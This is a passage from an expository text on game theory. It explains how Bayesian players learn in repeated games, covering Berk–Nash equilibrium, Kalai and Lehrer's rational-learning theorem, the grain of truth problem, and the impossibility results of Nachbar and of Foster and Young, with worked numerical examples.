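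The builders can follow the rule without knowing how the device works. If they see each other's work, builder 1 only has to notice that builder 2 repairs the road half the time when builder 1's gate is wet and every time when it is dry. He doesn't need to know that builder 2 has a gate. Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Games and Equilibria* defines a subjective correlated equilibrium for players who rely on their own assessments in this way. The paper grew out of an earlier one, *Bounded Learning Leads to Correlated Equilibrium*.

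### Slot machines and competing firms

Kalai and Lehrer also drop the assumption that players know the game. They apply subjective equilibrium to multi-armed bandits (slot machines with several levers whose payouts the gambler does not know) and to repeated Cournot oligopoly, in which a few firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price.

The market example becomes a one-player bandit if a machine replaces the other player. One lever pays 0.5 every time. The other pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the gambler assigns probability 0.3 to the first case. If his γ is below 4/7, he never pulls the second lever. With a single player, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal strategy in the actual environment, so he isn't playing one if the second lever pays 1. Seeing every pull doesn't help, because his error is about the machine. The proof for perfect monitoring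 repaired false beliefs by changing what the other players would do, and this game has no other players. The proof has the same limit in a game with several players if one of them is wrong about his own payoffs.

If several gamblers play identical machines and see each other's results, they all learn from one gambler's experiment. One gambler patient or optimistic enough to try the second lever therefore corrects the others' false beliefs. But each would rather leave the experiment to someone else. For γ = 0.6, a gambler playing alone values trying the second lever at 0.51, slightly more than the 0.5 from the safe lever. If another gambler is about to try it, waiting one round is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.59.

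In a Cournot market, a firm may be wrong about how its own output affects the price. Suppose two firms can each produce q units at a cost of q²/2, and the price is 12 minus total output. Each firm sees only its own output and the price, and believes that the price will be 4 however much it produces. It therefore produces 4 units, which maximises its expected profit of 4q − q²/2. Total output is 8, so the price is 4, and each firm earns the profit of 8 that it expected.

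If firm 2 keeps producing 4 units, firm 1 could earn 10.67 by cutting its output to 2.67, which would raise the price. It never tries this, because it expects the price to stay at 4. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm produces 3 units, the price is 6, and each earns 13.5. Because of the false belief, both firms earn less and their customers pay a lower price. Arslan and Yüksel study mistakes of this kind. This one persists because neither firm ever varies its output.

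### When every available model is wrong

In the examples so far, the players' beliefs fit what they saw. However, a player's prior may contain no environment that fits. He will then keep making wrong predictions, but Bayes' rule still moves his probabilities towards the environments that fit best. Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* for such players, in which each player's strategy is optimal given his beliefs, and his beliefs give positive probability only to the best-fitting environments among those he considers possible.

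They measure fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in statistics of how far one probability distribution is from another. Leaving out private signals, the misfit of a candidate environment ν for a player who uses the same strategy π_i every round is

K(ν) = Σ π_i(a) × Σ σ_i(e | a) × ln[σ_i(e | a) / ν(e | a)]

The inner sum is the average logarithm of the ratio of a percept e's true probability to its probability under ν. The outer sum weights each action a by how often the player takes it, so errors about actions he never takes don't count. K(ν) is zero if ν is correct about every action the player takes, and positive otherwise.

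This measure follows from Bayes' rule. After t rounds, the evidence has multiplied the odds of ν against another candidate ν′ by roughly e^(−t(K(ν) − K(ν′))). If the misfit K(ν) exceeds K(ν′) by 0.1, the odds of ν fall by a factor of about 22,000 in 100 rounds. In the long run, only the candidates with the smallest misfit keep any probability.

Self-confirming equilibrium and Nash equilibrium are special cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the true environment is among the candidates, the smallest misfit is zero, so the player is correct about the consequences of the actions he takes, and a Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the best-fitting candidates also agree about the consequences of the actions he doesn't take, it is a Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo call this second condition strong identification. It doesn't hold for the player who stays out, because a kind opponent and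 a hostile one both fit his experience perfectly and differ only in what would happen if he entered.

| equilibrium | what each player's beliefs must get right |
|---|---|
| Nash | the results of every action, including those he never takes |
| subjective | everything he observes in actual play |
| self-confirming | the others' moves along the path of play, or, with imperfect feedback, his own observations |
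| Berk–Nash | as much as the best-fitting possibility in his prior gets right |

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. On average, he sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so his average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. He believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, which he considers impossible.

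He cannot settle on either price. If he always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. That fit correctly predicts sales at 2, but it also predicts 10 sales and revenue of 100 at the high price, so he wants to switch. If he always charges 10, every line that fits predicts more revenue at 2. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, he charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and he believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. He therefore expects revenue of 66.67 at either price. His average revenue is 66.67, but his sales forecasts are wrong at both prices. At the high price, he expects 6.67 sales and gets 2.

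How much a wrong model harms a player depends on which part of it is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a worker who pays a progressive tax, so the rate on the last pound he earns is higher than his average rate. If he thinks that every pound is taxed at the average rate, he works more than is best for him. If he instead fits a straight line, with a fixed amount plus a constant rate on each pound, he works exactly the right amount under the assumptions of the example, although the true schedule is curved. This is because his choice depends only on the slope of the line, which is correct at his income.

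In another of their examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, but the student's results are pure luck. An unusually bad performance tends to be followed by a better one, and an unusually good one by a worse one, whatever the instructor does. He does not allow for this, so he concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, and he criticises even some above-average performances. He will not correct this mistake with more data, because performances really do tend to improve after criticism and worsen after praise.

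Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the players' sets of candidates meet some technical conditions. Esponda and Pouzo also prove that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their players look only one round ahead and assume that the probabilities they face never change, even though the other players are learning too. Small random changes in payoffs keep behaviour from jumping when beliefs barely move. The theorem does not rule out behaviour that never settles down, such as a monopolist who keeps alternating between long runs of low prices and long runs of high ones.

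## Do Bayes-optimal players learn to play an equilibrium in a game they know?

Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that Bayes-optimal players can learn to play an equilibrium, even if they start with poor beliefs about one another. The main condition is that no player's prior rules out what actually happens. Wyeth and colleagues find the theorem particularly impressive because its players only maximise expected reward, with no added rule that makes them explore.

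### The theorem

Suppose finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, play a repeated game, and each follows a Bayes-optimal strategy. The theorem makes six assumptions.

| assumption | why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| the same game repeats forever | learning can take any number of rounds |
| players discount future rewards | the distant future hardly affects a player's choices |
| perfect monitoring | a player who predicts all he sees also predicts the others' actions |
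| each player knows his own payoffs | a false belief about payoffs could last forever, as with the gambler who never pulls the second lever |
| beliefs about different opponents are independent | a single strategy for each opponent can then represent them |
| absolute continuity | the evidence can lead each player to correct forecasts |

Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round T after which the players always play ε-like some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. T depends on how play unfolds, so nobody can specify it in advance.

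The players must know the game, but they don't need to know one another's payoffs or share a prior. All of them must also be Bayesian, as Leike and colleagues stress, but none of them has to believe that the others are.

### What "plays ε-like" means

A set of strategies determines a probability distribution over infinite sequences of joint actions. Let P and Q be two such distributions. Kalai and Lehrer call them ε-close if there is a set G of sequences that has probability above 1 − ε under both, and if every event A within G satisfies

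(1 − ε) Q(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ (1 + ε) Q(A)

One set of strategies plays ε-like another if their distributions are ε-close. The condition limits the ratio of the two probabilities, so it also constrains rare events. With ε = 0.1, an event within G that has probability 0.001 under Q must have probability between 0.0009 and 0.0011 under P.

*Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) instead states the theorem with total variation, which is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) over all events A, though Levy doubles it. This doesn't affect the theorem, because if either distance shrinks to zero, so does the other.

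Both measures are demanding because they cover the whole future. Suppose one player never defects and another defects with probability 0.001 in each round. Forecasts of their play differ by 0.001 for the next round, by about 0.04 for the next 44 rounds, and by 1 for the whole future, because the second player is certain to defect eventually.

But "ε-like" concerns only actual play, so two players who always cooperate play exactly like two who follow grim trigger.

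### Absolute continuity

Let P now be the distribution of actual play and Q the distribution that player i expects, given his own strategy and his beliefs about the others. Absolute continuity requires every event with positive probability under P to have positive probability under Q. This must hold for events about the whole infinite play as well as for finite histories. A player who expects his opponent to defect with probability 0.001 in each round gives positive probability to any finite run of cooperation. But he gives probability zero to the opponent cooperating forever, so the condition fails if the opponent never defects.

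The simplest way to meet the condition is to give the others' actual strategies some positive prior weight w. Then

Q = wP + (1 − w)P′

where P′ is what he expects if they use other strategies. Levy calls this a grain of truth and notes that it is equivalent to a limit on how many times more probable any event can be under P than under Q. Here the limit is 1/w.

The grain-of-truth condition must hold for every player. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies, and the first wins when the coins match. The second player is certain that the first tosses a fair coin every round, so he always shows heads, which is optimal given that belief. The first player assigns probability 0.01 to the second always showing heads and 0.99 to the second tossing a fair coin every round. The first player therefore shows heads every round and always wins. His beliefs have a grain of truth with w = 0.01, but the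 second player's do not, because he assigns probability zero to an endless run of heads. The second player never learns and keeps losing, so play never approaches the equilibrium. Whether all players' beliefs can meet the condition at once is a harder question.

### Why forecasts converge

The proof starts with Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem on *merging of opinions*. By this theorem, the total variation distance between a player's forecast of the whole future and its true distribution shrinks to zero with probability 1 if absolute continuity holds.

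The proof follows the ratio P(h)/Q(h), where h is the history so far. Under absolute continuity, this ratio settles down to a positive, finite number with probability 1. For any event A that may follow h,

P(h and A) / Q(h and A) = [P(h) / Q(h)] × [P(A | h) / Q(A | h)]

Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, the last factor must be close to 1 for nearly everything that can still happen, so the player's forecasts are nearly correct.

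For the first player in matching pennies, the ratio rises from 1 towards 100, which is 1/w. The errors in the table are total variation distances.

| heads so far | P(h)/Q(h) | forecast of heads next | error about the next round | error about the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.537 | 0.463 | 0.925 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0.607 |
| 9 | 83.8 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.162 |
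| 12 | 97.6 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

### From correct forecasts to equilibrium play

A Bayes-optimal player's plan stays optimal after every history that he thought possible, and absolute continuity ensures that actual play produces only such histories. So once every player's forecasts of actual play are nearly correct, each is following a strategy that is optimal given those forecasts, and the players are in an approximate subjective equilibrium.

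If the forecasts were exactly right, the players would play as in a Nash equilibrium, by the argument about what each player expects after a deviation. For forecasts that are only nearly right, *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) adapts a proof by Kalai and Lehrer that starts with a finite number of rounds, K.

1. Suppose the claim were false. Then there would be a sequence of approximate subjective equilibria whose forecasting errors shrink to zero, but whose play always stays some fixed distance away from that of every Nash equilibrium.
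2. In K rounds there are finitely many histories, so a strategy is a finite list of probabilities. Some of the strategies and beliefs in the sequence must therefore converge to a limit.
3. At the limit the forecasting errors are zero, so the play is that of a Nash equilibrium. But strategies far along the sequence play almost exactly like the limit, which contradicts the first step.

To extend this to an infinite game, we have the players follow the K-round equilibrium first and then return to their actual strategies. These combined strategies produce play close to actual play for K rounds, and after that they continue as the actual strategies would from any shared history. A player might gain by deviating in a way that affects rewards after round K, but those rounds have a total weight of only γ^K, which is below 0.01 for γ = 0.9 and K = 44. The combined strategies therefore form an ε-Nash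 equilibrium rather than an exact one. Because the proof is by contradiction, it doesn't establish how accurate the forecasts must be for a given ε.

### How many forecasts can be badly wrong?

For forecasts of the next round alone, we can count the errors. The measure is relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Adding up its expected value over the first n rounds gives the relative entropy of those n rounds taken together:

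Σ expected relative entropy in round t = expectation of ln[P(h) / Q(h)] ≤ ln(1/w)

where h is the history after n rounds. The inequality holds because P(h)/Q(h) can never exceed 1/w. For w = 0.01, the total is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however long the game lasts.

Relative entropy is at least twice the square of the total variation distance (Pinsker's inequality). Each round with an error above 0.1 therefore adds at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to the total relative entropy. The expected number of such rounds is at most 4.6/0.02, or about 230.

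The bound grows slowly as the prior weight falls, and is about 690 for a weight of one in a million. It is more sensitive to the accuracy we want. Counting errors above 0.05 instead of 0.1 raises it from 230 to about 920.

In the matching pennies example, only the first nine rounds have an error above 0.1, because a fair coin soon looks very different from a player who always shows heads. Similar possibilities take longer to tell apart. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin, but the player gives this probability 0.01 and gives the other 0.99 to a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The error starts at 0.099, and in a typical run it takes about 225 rounds to fall to about 0.05, when the player considers the two coins equally likely.

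*Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) uses relative entropy in the same way to bound the expected average error of one-step forecasts. With w = 0.01, this error over the first 1,000 rounds is at most √(4.6/2,000), or about 0.05. *The speed of rational learning* (Sandroni and Smorodinsky, 1999) shows that under absolute continuity the error shrinks at a rate of 1/√t, except in a set of rounds whose share of all rounds goes to zero.

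### Why the bound does not cover the whole future

A player's bad predictions can come late in the game. Suppose the first player in matching pennies assigns probability 0.99 to his opponent always showing heads and 0.01 to his opponent showing heads for 999 rounds and tails forever after. The opponent actually follows the second strategy. For 999 rounds the player predicts every action correctly, but he doesn't learn which strategy he faces because he would see heads under either one. In round 1,000 he gives tails a probability of 0.01 and the opponent shows tails, after which he predicts every action correctly again.

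He has made only one bad one-step forecast, and that round accounted for the whole ln 100. But his forecast of the whole future had an error of 0.99 throughout the first 999 rounds. If the switch came in round 1,000,000, the error would last a thousand times longer with the same prior weights.

Merging still occurs, because the total expected relative entropy is finite and so the expected amount left in the remaining rounds tends to zero. But the prior weight w does not determine how quickly this happens, so it gives no upper limit on the round T in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. A player can have forecast very accurately so far and still be wrong about something that matters to him.

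### Which equilibrium do the players reach?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has good and bad equilibria, and the players' priors can determine which kind they play. Suppose γ = 0.9, and each player thinks the other follows grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Each then cooperates in the first round if q is at least 1/18.

If both players have q = 0.1, both cooperate in the first round. Each concludes that the other follows grim trigger, and they cooperate forever, with a value of 3 each. If both have q = 0.01, they defect in the first round and forever after, with a value of 1 each. Both pairs meet the assumptions of the theorem, and both play an equilibrium. An observer who knew the game but not the priors could not predict which equilibrium a pair would play.

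Play also need not settle on one equilibrium, since players may rotate among several, as Levy points out. For example, if two builders with repair costs of 0.3 take turns repairing the muddy road, the remaining play is one equilibrium on days when builder 1 starts and another on days when builder 2 does. The theorem guarantees only that at each late round, the remaining play is close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

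Kalai and Lehrer also apply their theorem to players with Harsanyi's types. They assume that chance draws the types independently, that each player's payoffs depend only on his own type and everyone's actions, and that the players start in a Bayesian equilibrium. With finitely many types, absolute continuity then follows, because each player's prior gives positive weight to the others' true types. If builder 2's cost is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, builder 1's forecasts have a grain of truth with w = 1/2, and he should expect at most about 35 rounds with an error above 0.1.

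In time, the players play almost like an ε-Nash equilibrium of the game with their true payoffs, even if they never learn those payoffs. They can fail to learn them when two types behave alike from some point on, because the other players then can't tell the types apart. They can still predict future play without doing so.

### Play that stays away from every exact equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must also approach the set of exact Nash equilibria. Levy showed that it need not, using a game with six players: C, D and four A-players, who each choose L or R.

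C and D want to make the same choice. Each earns 2 if both choose L, 1 if both choose R, and 0 otherwise. An A-player always earns 0 for R. For L, he earns 2 if D chooses L. If D chooses R, he earns

c − (x − ½)(y − ½)(z − ½)

where c is the probability that C chooses L, and x, y and z are the probabilities that the other three A-players choose L.

In most rounds, everyone chooses L. In special rounds, C and D choose R, but the others wrongly believe that C will choose L with a small probability δ³. Each A-player chooses L with probability ½ + δ. An A-player then expects δ³ − δ³ = 0 from L, the same as from R, so he is willing to randomise. With δ = 0.1, the belief is off by only 0.001, yet it supports choice probabilities that differ from ½ by 0.1.

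If the A-players knew that c was 0, each would expect −δ³ from L and switch to R. An exact equilibrium could keep them choosing L only if later rewards made up for the loss. Levy prevents this by separating the special rounds with longer and longer stretches in which everyone chooses L. No one wants to disrupt these stretches, and the next special round is too far away to affect anyone's choice.

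The size of δ shrinks from one special round to the next, for example in proportion to 1/√n in the nth. The sum of δ³ over all special rounds is then finite, which is enough for everyone's beliefs to contain a grain of truth. But the sum of δ² is infinite, so actual play is *mutually singular* with the play of every exact equilibrium. This means that for each equilibrium, some event has probability 1 in actual play and probability 0 in that equilibrium, so someone who watched the whole infinite game could rule that equilibrium out.

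The players would hardly notice, because in a special round with δ = 0.1, an A-player could gain less than 0.001 by switching to R. Levy also recalls a second result from Kalai and Lehrer's paper, that play over any fixed number of rounds ahead becomes arbitrarily close to that of an exact equilibrium. The small differences add up only over an infinite future. Players can therefore be sure of approaching an exact equilibrium over a fixed horizon, or an approximate one over the whole future, but not an exact one over the whole future.

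The false belief about C can also come from ordinary uncertainty about his payoffs. In Levy's second version, C has two equally likely types, one with the payoffs above and one that earns 0 whatever happens. The indifferent type occasionally chooses L in special rounds. If C is the first type, the others see him choose R in every special round, but the probability they assign to that type never rises above 2/3. The play is still mutually singular with every exact equilibrium of the game they are actually playing.

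The payoffs in Levy's example are finely balanced. He left open whether such examples are rare among games and whether one exists with only two players.

### When players see only their own percepts

Merging does not require perfect monitoring. If each player's believed environment ξ_i gives positive probability to every event about his own percepts that has positive probability in actual play, his forecasts of those percepts converge to their actual probabilities, and the bound on one-step errors still applies. Each player's strategy is also optimal given his beliefs, so the players still reach an approximate subjective equilibrium.

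Players may get no further than predicting their own results. The builder who bids 80 every week predicts his results perfectly from the start, so the total relative entropy of his forecasts is zero, but he never discovers that 85 would win.

### Weaker conditions on beliefs

Absolute continuity is sufficient for learning an equilibrium but not necessary. Suppose two cyclists meet on a narrow path every morning and each keeps left or right. Both earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. Each thinks the other keeps left with some fixed probability and considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. On the first morning, both happen to keep left.

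After seeing the other keep left on each of the first k mornings, a cyclist assigns probability (k + 1)/(k + 2) to the other keeping left the next morning. Both therefore keep left forever, which is a Nash equilibrium. After 99 mornings, each assigns probability 0.99 to the other keeping left the next morning and 0.91 to the other keeping left on all of the next ten. But each always assigns probability zero to the other keeping left forever, so absolute continuity fails and their forecasts of the whole future never become correct.

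Norman uses a weaker measure of distance, introduced by Sandroni in 1998, that gives less weight to the distant future. It adds up the total variation over the next round, the next two rounds, the next three and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. By this measure, each cyclist's error is about 0.02 after 99 mornings and shrinks to zero as they continue. This is enough for players who discount future payoffs, because errors about the distant future hardly affect what they should do now.

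Norman proves that two players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium in this weaker sense if they use nearly optimal strategies and learn to predict the play that those strategies produce. They need not learn to predict play that such strategies would never produce. One of his examples is a coordination game in which each player knows that the other's strategy looks back at most a fixed number of rounds, and has a uniform prior over all such strategies. No single strategy has positive prior probability, but there are nearly optimal strategies with which the players eventually make the same choice every round and learn to expect it. The players must know the limit on memory, because otherwise an opponent who had behaved regularly for any length of time could still do something new.

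Noguchi (2015), in *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium*, constructs for any ε a single set of priors that leads players to an ε-Nash equilibrium in every repeated game with perfect monitoring and slightly perturbed payoffs, whatever their discount factor. Norman explains that Noguchi chose these priors so that updating them amounts to testing hypotheses about the opponent and searching at random for new ones. The players choose only approximately optimal actions, so the result does not show that exactly Bayes-optimal players would learn to play an equilibrium of matching pennies.

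If players of matching pennies held the cyclists' beliefs, each thinking that the other showed heads with a fixed probability, each would keep adjusting to the other's record, and neither would behave as the other assumed. Norman finds that even under his weaker condition, this conflict remains for impatient players in this game if they consider a set of strategies broad enough to avoid building coordination into their beliefs.

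## Why is it hard for each player's beliefs to include the others' optimal strategies?

Players of matching pennies who hold the cyclists' beliefs rule out the strategies that those beliefs lead them to use. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that this doesn't happen. Finding beliefs that meet this assumption is the *grain of truth problem*. We want a class of strategies that contains a Bayes-optimal strategy for each player, given that player's beliefs over the class. Those beliefs must also satisfy absolute continuity whenever the other players use strategies from the class.

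Wyeth and colleagues call the grain of truth *strong* if the prior gives positive weight to the player's actual subjective environment. They point out that any Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution, in which each player's class contains only his equilibrium strategy. Everyone is then certain of what the others will do and has nothing to learn, so the problem is to find a class that is also reasonably large.

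### A class that works

One solution for the repeated prisoner's dilemma goes back to Kalai and Lehrer. Let g_t be the strategy that cooperates until t rounds have passed or either player has defected, and then defects forever. Then g_0 always defects, and g_∞ is grim trigger.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 uses one of these strategies. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so player 1 should do the same. Until then, he only has to decide how long to keep cooperating. If he chooses t rounds, he is following g_t, and if he chooses never to defect first, he is following g_∞. His best response is therefore in the class whatever his prior.

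For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and each player is 99 per cent sure that the other uses g_10, with the remaining 1 per cent spread over the rest of the class. Each wants to defect one round before the other, so both use g_9. They cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth. Each had considered this unlikely but possible, and from then on both correctly expect endless defection. Leike and colleagues note that with this class, Bayes-optimal players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

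### Adding tit for tat

*Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. Leike and colleagues point out that adding it to the class can leave the best response outside the class. Suppose γ = 0.9, and player 1 assigns probability 0.9 to player 2 using g_1 and probability 0.1 to player 2 using tit for tat. The table gives total discounted rewards.

| player 1's strategy | against g_1 | against tit for tat | expected total |
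|---|---|---|---|
| always defect (g_0) | 13 | 13 | 13.00 |
| cooperate once, then defect forever (g_1) | 12 | 14.7 | 12.27 |
| grim trigger or tit for tat | 11.1 | 30 | 12.99 |
| cooperate, defect, then cooperate forever if player 2 cooperated in round 2 | 12 | 28.47 | 13.65 |

The last strategy is the best. Defecting in round 2 protects player 1 against g_1. If player 2 cooperates in that round, he must be using tit for tat, so player 1 accepts one round of retaliation and then gets lasting cooperation. This strategy is not in the enlarged class, because no g_t cooperates again after defecting, and tit for tat would not have defected in round 2.

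The class still contains a best response for some priors. For instance, a player who is confident that cooperation will last can do no better than grim trigger. But other priors now lead to best responses outside the class, and adding the new strategy would not fix this, since players would then have to respond to that strategy too. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the environment he is learning about.

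### Why not include every strategy?

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior can give every strategy in it positive probability. Even a player who ignores everything he sees can play any infinite sequence of heads and tails. There are uncountably many such sequences, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many.

The cyclists learned to predict each other's next action without giving positive probability to any single strategy, so a prior spread over uncountably many strategies can sometimes work. However, Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996) shows that no prior lets a player learn to predict every strategy. For any forecasting method, some opponent shows heads whenever the forecast probability of heads is at most 1/2, and tails otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. Against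 a player with the cyclists' beliefs, this opponent alternates heads and tails. The player never notices the pattern, and his forecasts of heads are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on.

We could instead include only *computable* strategies, those that a computer program can carry out. Programs are finite texts, so there are countably many, and a prior can give positive probability to every computable strategy. But now the best response may not be computable.

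If a program could calculate the prior, another program could use it to approximate the posterior, look far enough ahead and find a nearly optimal action. But no program can list all the computable strategies. If one could list them as s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on, a second program could run s_n in round n and choose a different action. That strategy would be computable but would differ from every strategy on the list, which is a contradiction. Listing all programs doesn't help, because some run forever without choosing an action, and no program can reliably identify them.

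Nachbar proves that in matching pennies, no computable strategy stays close to optimal for a prior that covers all computable strategies. Other games can be easier. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an impatient player can play optimally by always defecting, which takes a very short program. Later work avoided the problem for games in general by using reflective oracles, devices that programs can consult and that sometimes answer at random.

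### Nachbar's theorem

The conflict does not depend on computability. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers two players in a known repeated game with perfect monitoring and discounting. Each player has a set of strategies that his opponent thinks he might use, and Nachbar's theorem concerns five conditions on these sets.

| condition | what it requires |
|---|---|
| learnability | if both players use strategies from the sets, each learns to forecast the other's next action, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds |
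| caution | if a set contains a strategy, it also contains the versions with relabelled actions, such as heads and tails swapped |
| symmetry | if one player might follow some pattern of play, the other might follow it too, with his own actions in place of the first player's |
| purity | if a set contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains one that never randomises and takes only actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability |
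| consistency | each player's set contains a best response to his own beliefs |

The paper combines caution, symmetry and purity into a diversity condition called CSP. According to the encyclopedia article *Belief Learning*, any standard limit on complexity satisfies CSP if it is the same for both players. An example is the set of all strategies that remember at most the last k rounds.

In matching pennies, where the first player wins if the sides match, the five conditions lead to a contradiction:

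1. By consistency, player 1's set contains a best response to his beliefs. If it randomises, purity gives a version that doesn't. That version, s, is also optimal, because an optimal player randomises only between equally good actions.
2. Let s′ be the strategy for player 2 that always shows the opposite side to s. It needs the same calculations as s with the two sides swapped, so by symmetry and caution it is in player 2's set. Nachbar calls it the *evil twin* of s.
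3. Suppose player 2 uses s′. Player 1 loses every round, and by learnability he comes to predict player 2's actions almost perfectly. He then expects to go on losing if he follows s, although tossing a coin would win half the time. So s is not optimal after all.

Player 2 does not have to actually use the twin. A Bayes-optimal strategy must be optimal after every history the player thinks possible, and learnability means that player 1 thinks the histories produced by s and s′ are possible.

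For impatient players, the theorem covers every game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. For players of any patience, it covers games in which the most each player can guarantee himself with a fixed action is less than he could earn by responding to a known mixture of the opponent's actions. In matching pennies, with rewards of 1 and 0, these amounts are 0 and 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also qualify, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because defecting is dominant.

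A strategy is sometimes its own evil twin. Suppose a phone call drops and each person can either redial or wait. They reconnect only if exactly one of them redials, so if both use the same non-randomising strategy every time this happens, they never reconnect. A person who could learn to predict someone using his own strategy would therefore find that strategy suboptimal. Nachbar concludes that a natural-sounding principle of rationality, that I should think it possible for my opponent to use any strategy that is optimal for me, leads to paradox.

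Suppose, for example, that each player of matching pennies thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin, and gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. Both start with heads. Player 1, who wants the pennies to match, now leans towards "always heads" and shows heads again. Player 2 leans the same way but wants them to differ, and so switches to tails.

Player 1 has seen one head and one tail, so he is certain that player 2 tosses a fair coin. He no longer cares which side he shows, so he may as well keep showing heads. Player 2 becomes ever more confident that player 1 always shows heads, and keeps showing tails. Player 1 therefore loses every round from the second onwards, while still believing that each toss is fair. Both players are Bayes-optimal, but each follows a strategy that responds to the other's first move, and neither considered such a strategy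 possible.

### What Nachbar concludes

Adding more complicated strategies to each player's beliefs doesn't help, because the best response becomes more complicated too. For example, if each player thinks the other remembers at most the last k rounds, his own best response needs a memory longer than k rounds. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that he is more sophisticated than his opponent. Each player in the finite interactive POMDP also assumes that he is more sophisticated than the others.

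Settling for nearly optimal strategies doesn't help either. Nachbar's earlier paper left largely open the case where players both randomise and optimise only approximately, but the later one shows that the conflict remains if the permitted loss is small enough. Suppose a randomising strategy is always within ε of optimal, and a deterministic version of it takes only actions that the original plays with probability above ξ. When discounted rewards are summed rather than averaged, the deterministic version loses at most ε/((1 − γ)ξ), so the evil-twin argument still applies.

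Nachbar concludes that players can both predict and optimise only if their beliefs rule out the right set of strategies before play begins. He does not claim that they must fail to reach an equilibrium. Two players of matching pennies who both toss fair coins satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition if each gives the other's coin-tossing a small positive probability. But if they also give positive probability to "always heads" or "always tails", tossing a coin forever is not optimal. Given these three possibilities, coin-tossing can be Bayes-optimal for both players only if their beliefs are in equilibrium from the start.

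He would rather give up the diversity condition than learnability or consistency. His definitions of caution and symmetry ignore the players' payoffs, and he allows that a better theory of prudent beliefs might use payoffs to justify excluding some strategies. He leaves that theory to future work.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, make no assumptions about which strategies the players consider possible. Their result covers any method of forecasting from observed actions, Bayesian or not. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, drawing each amount independently from a continuous distribution. Each player learns only his own payoffs, which then stay the same forever.

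Suppose first that the players care only about the current round. If both forecast well and neither randomises, each is almost certain what the other will show. One of them is then knowingly choosing the losing side, which is not optimal. So optimal players can forecast well only if they randomise, and an optimal player randomises only if he is exactly indifferent between heads and tails.

Such indifference almost never occurs. Suppose player 2 earns 1.013 for showing tails against heads, 0.996 for showing heads against tails, and 0 when the sides match. He is indifferent only if he thinks the probability that player 1 will show heads is exactly 0.996/2.009, or about 0.4958. If his forecast is 0.5, he shows tails for certain.

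His forecast depends only on his initial beliefs and the history, not on his own payoffs, because his payoffs contain no information about player 1. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, each with one forecast. Over the whole game there are only countably many forecasts, whereas the payoffs vary continuously. The probability that his payoffs make him indifferent at any of these forecasts is therefore zero.

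Patient players are harder to analyse because they might follow predictable patterns, such as taking turns to win, instead of randomising. Foster and Young rule this out by considering a long stretch of rounds in which both players forecast accurately. The game is nearly zero-sum, and each player can get about 1/2 per round by tossing coins, so both must expect about 1/2. If player 1 were almost certain to show heads next, player 2 could win that round, toss coins afterwards and earn more than 1/2. Both players must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch.

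Showing heads throughout the stretch must therefore be exactly as good for a player as showing tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, raising his payoffs for heads even slightly would break the tie, so a tie again has probability zero.

The theorem applies to small perturbations of any finite two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action with positive probability. With probability 1, at least one player's average squared forecasting error does not shrink to zero, and play does not approach an equilibrium. If the players care only about the current round, then in every round at least one of them forecasts badly. If they are patient, the theorem shows only that bad forecasts never become rare.

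Foster and Young conclude that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another from their actions, even in principle. The game can still look orderly from outside. For example, if each player of matching pennies responds to the other's past frequency of heads, their long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium, even though neither ever randomises.

### How defenders of rational learning have replied

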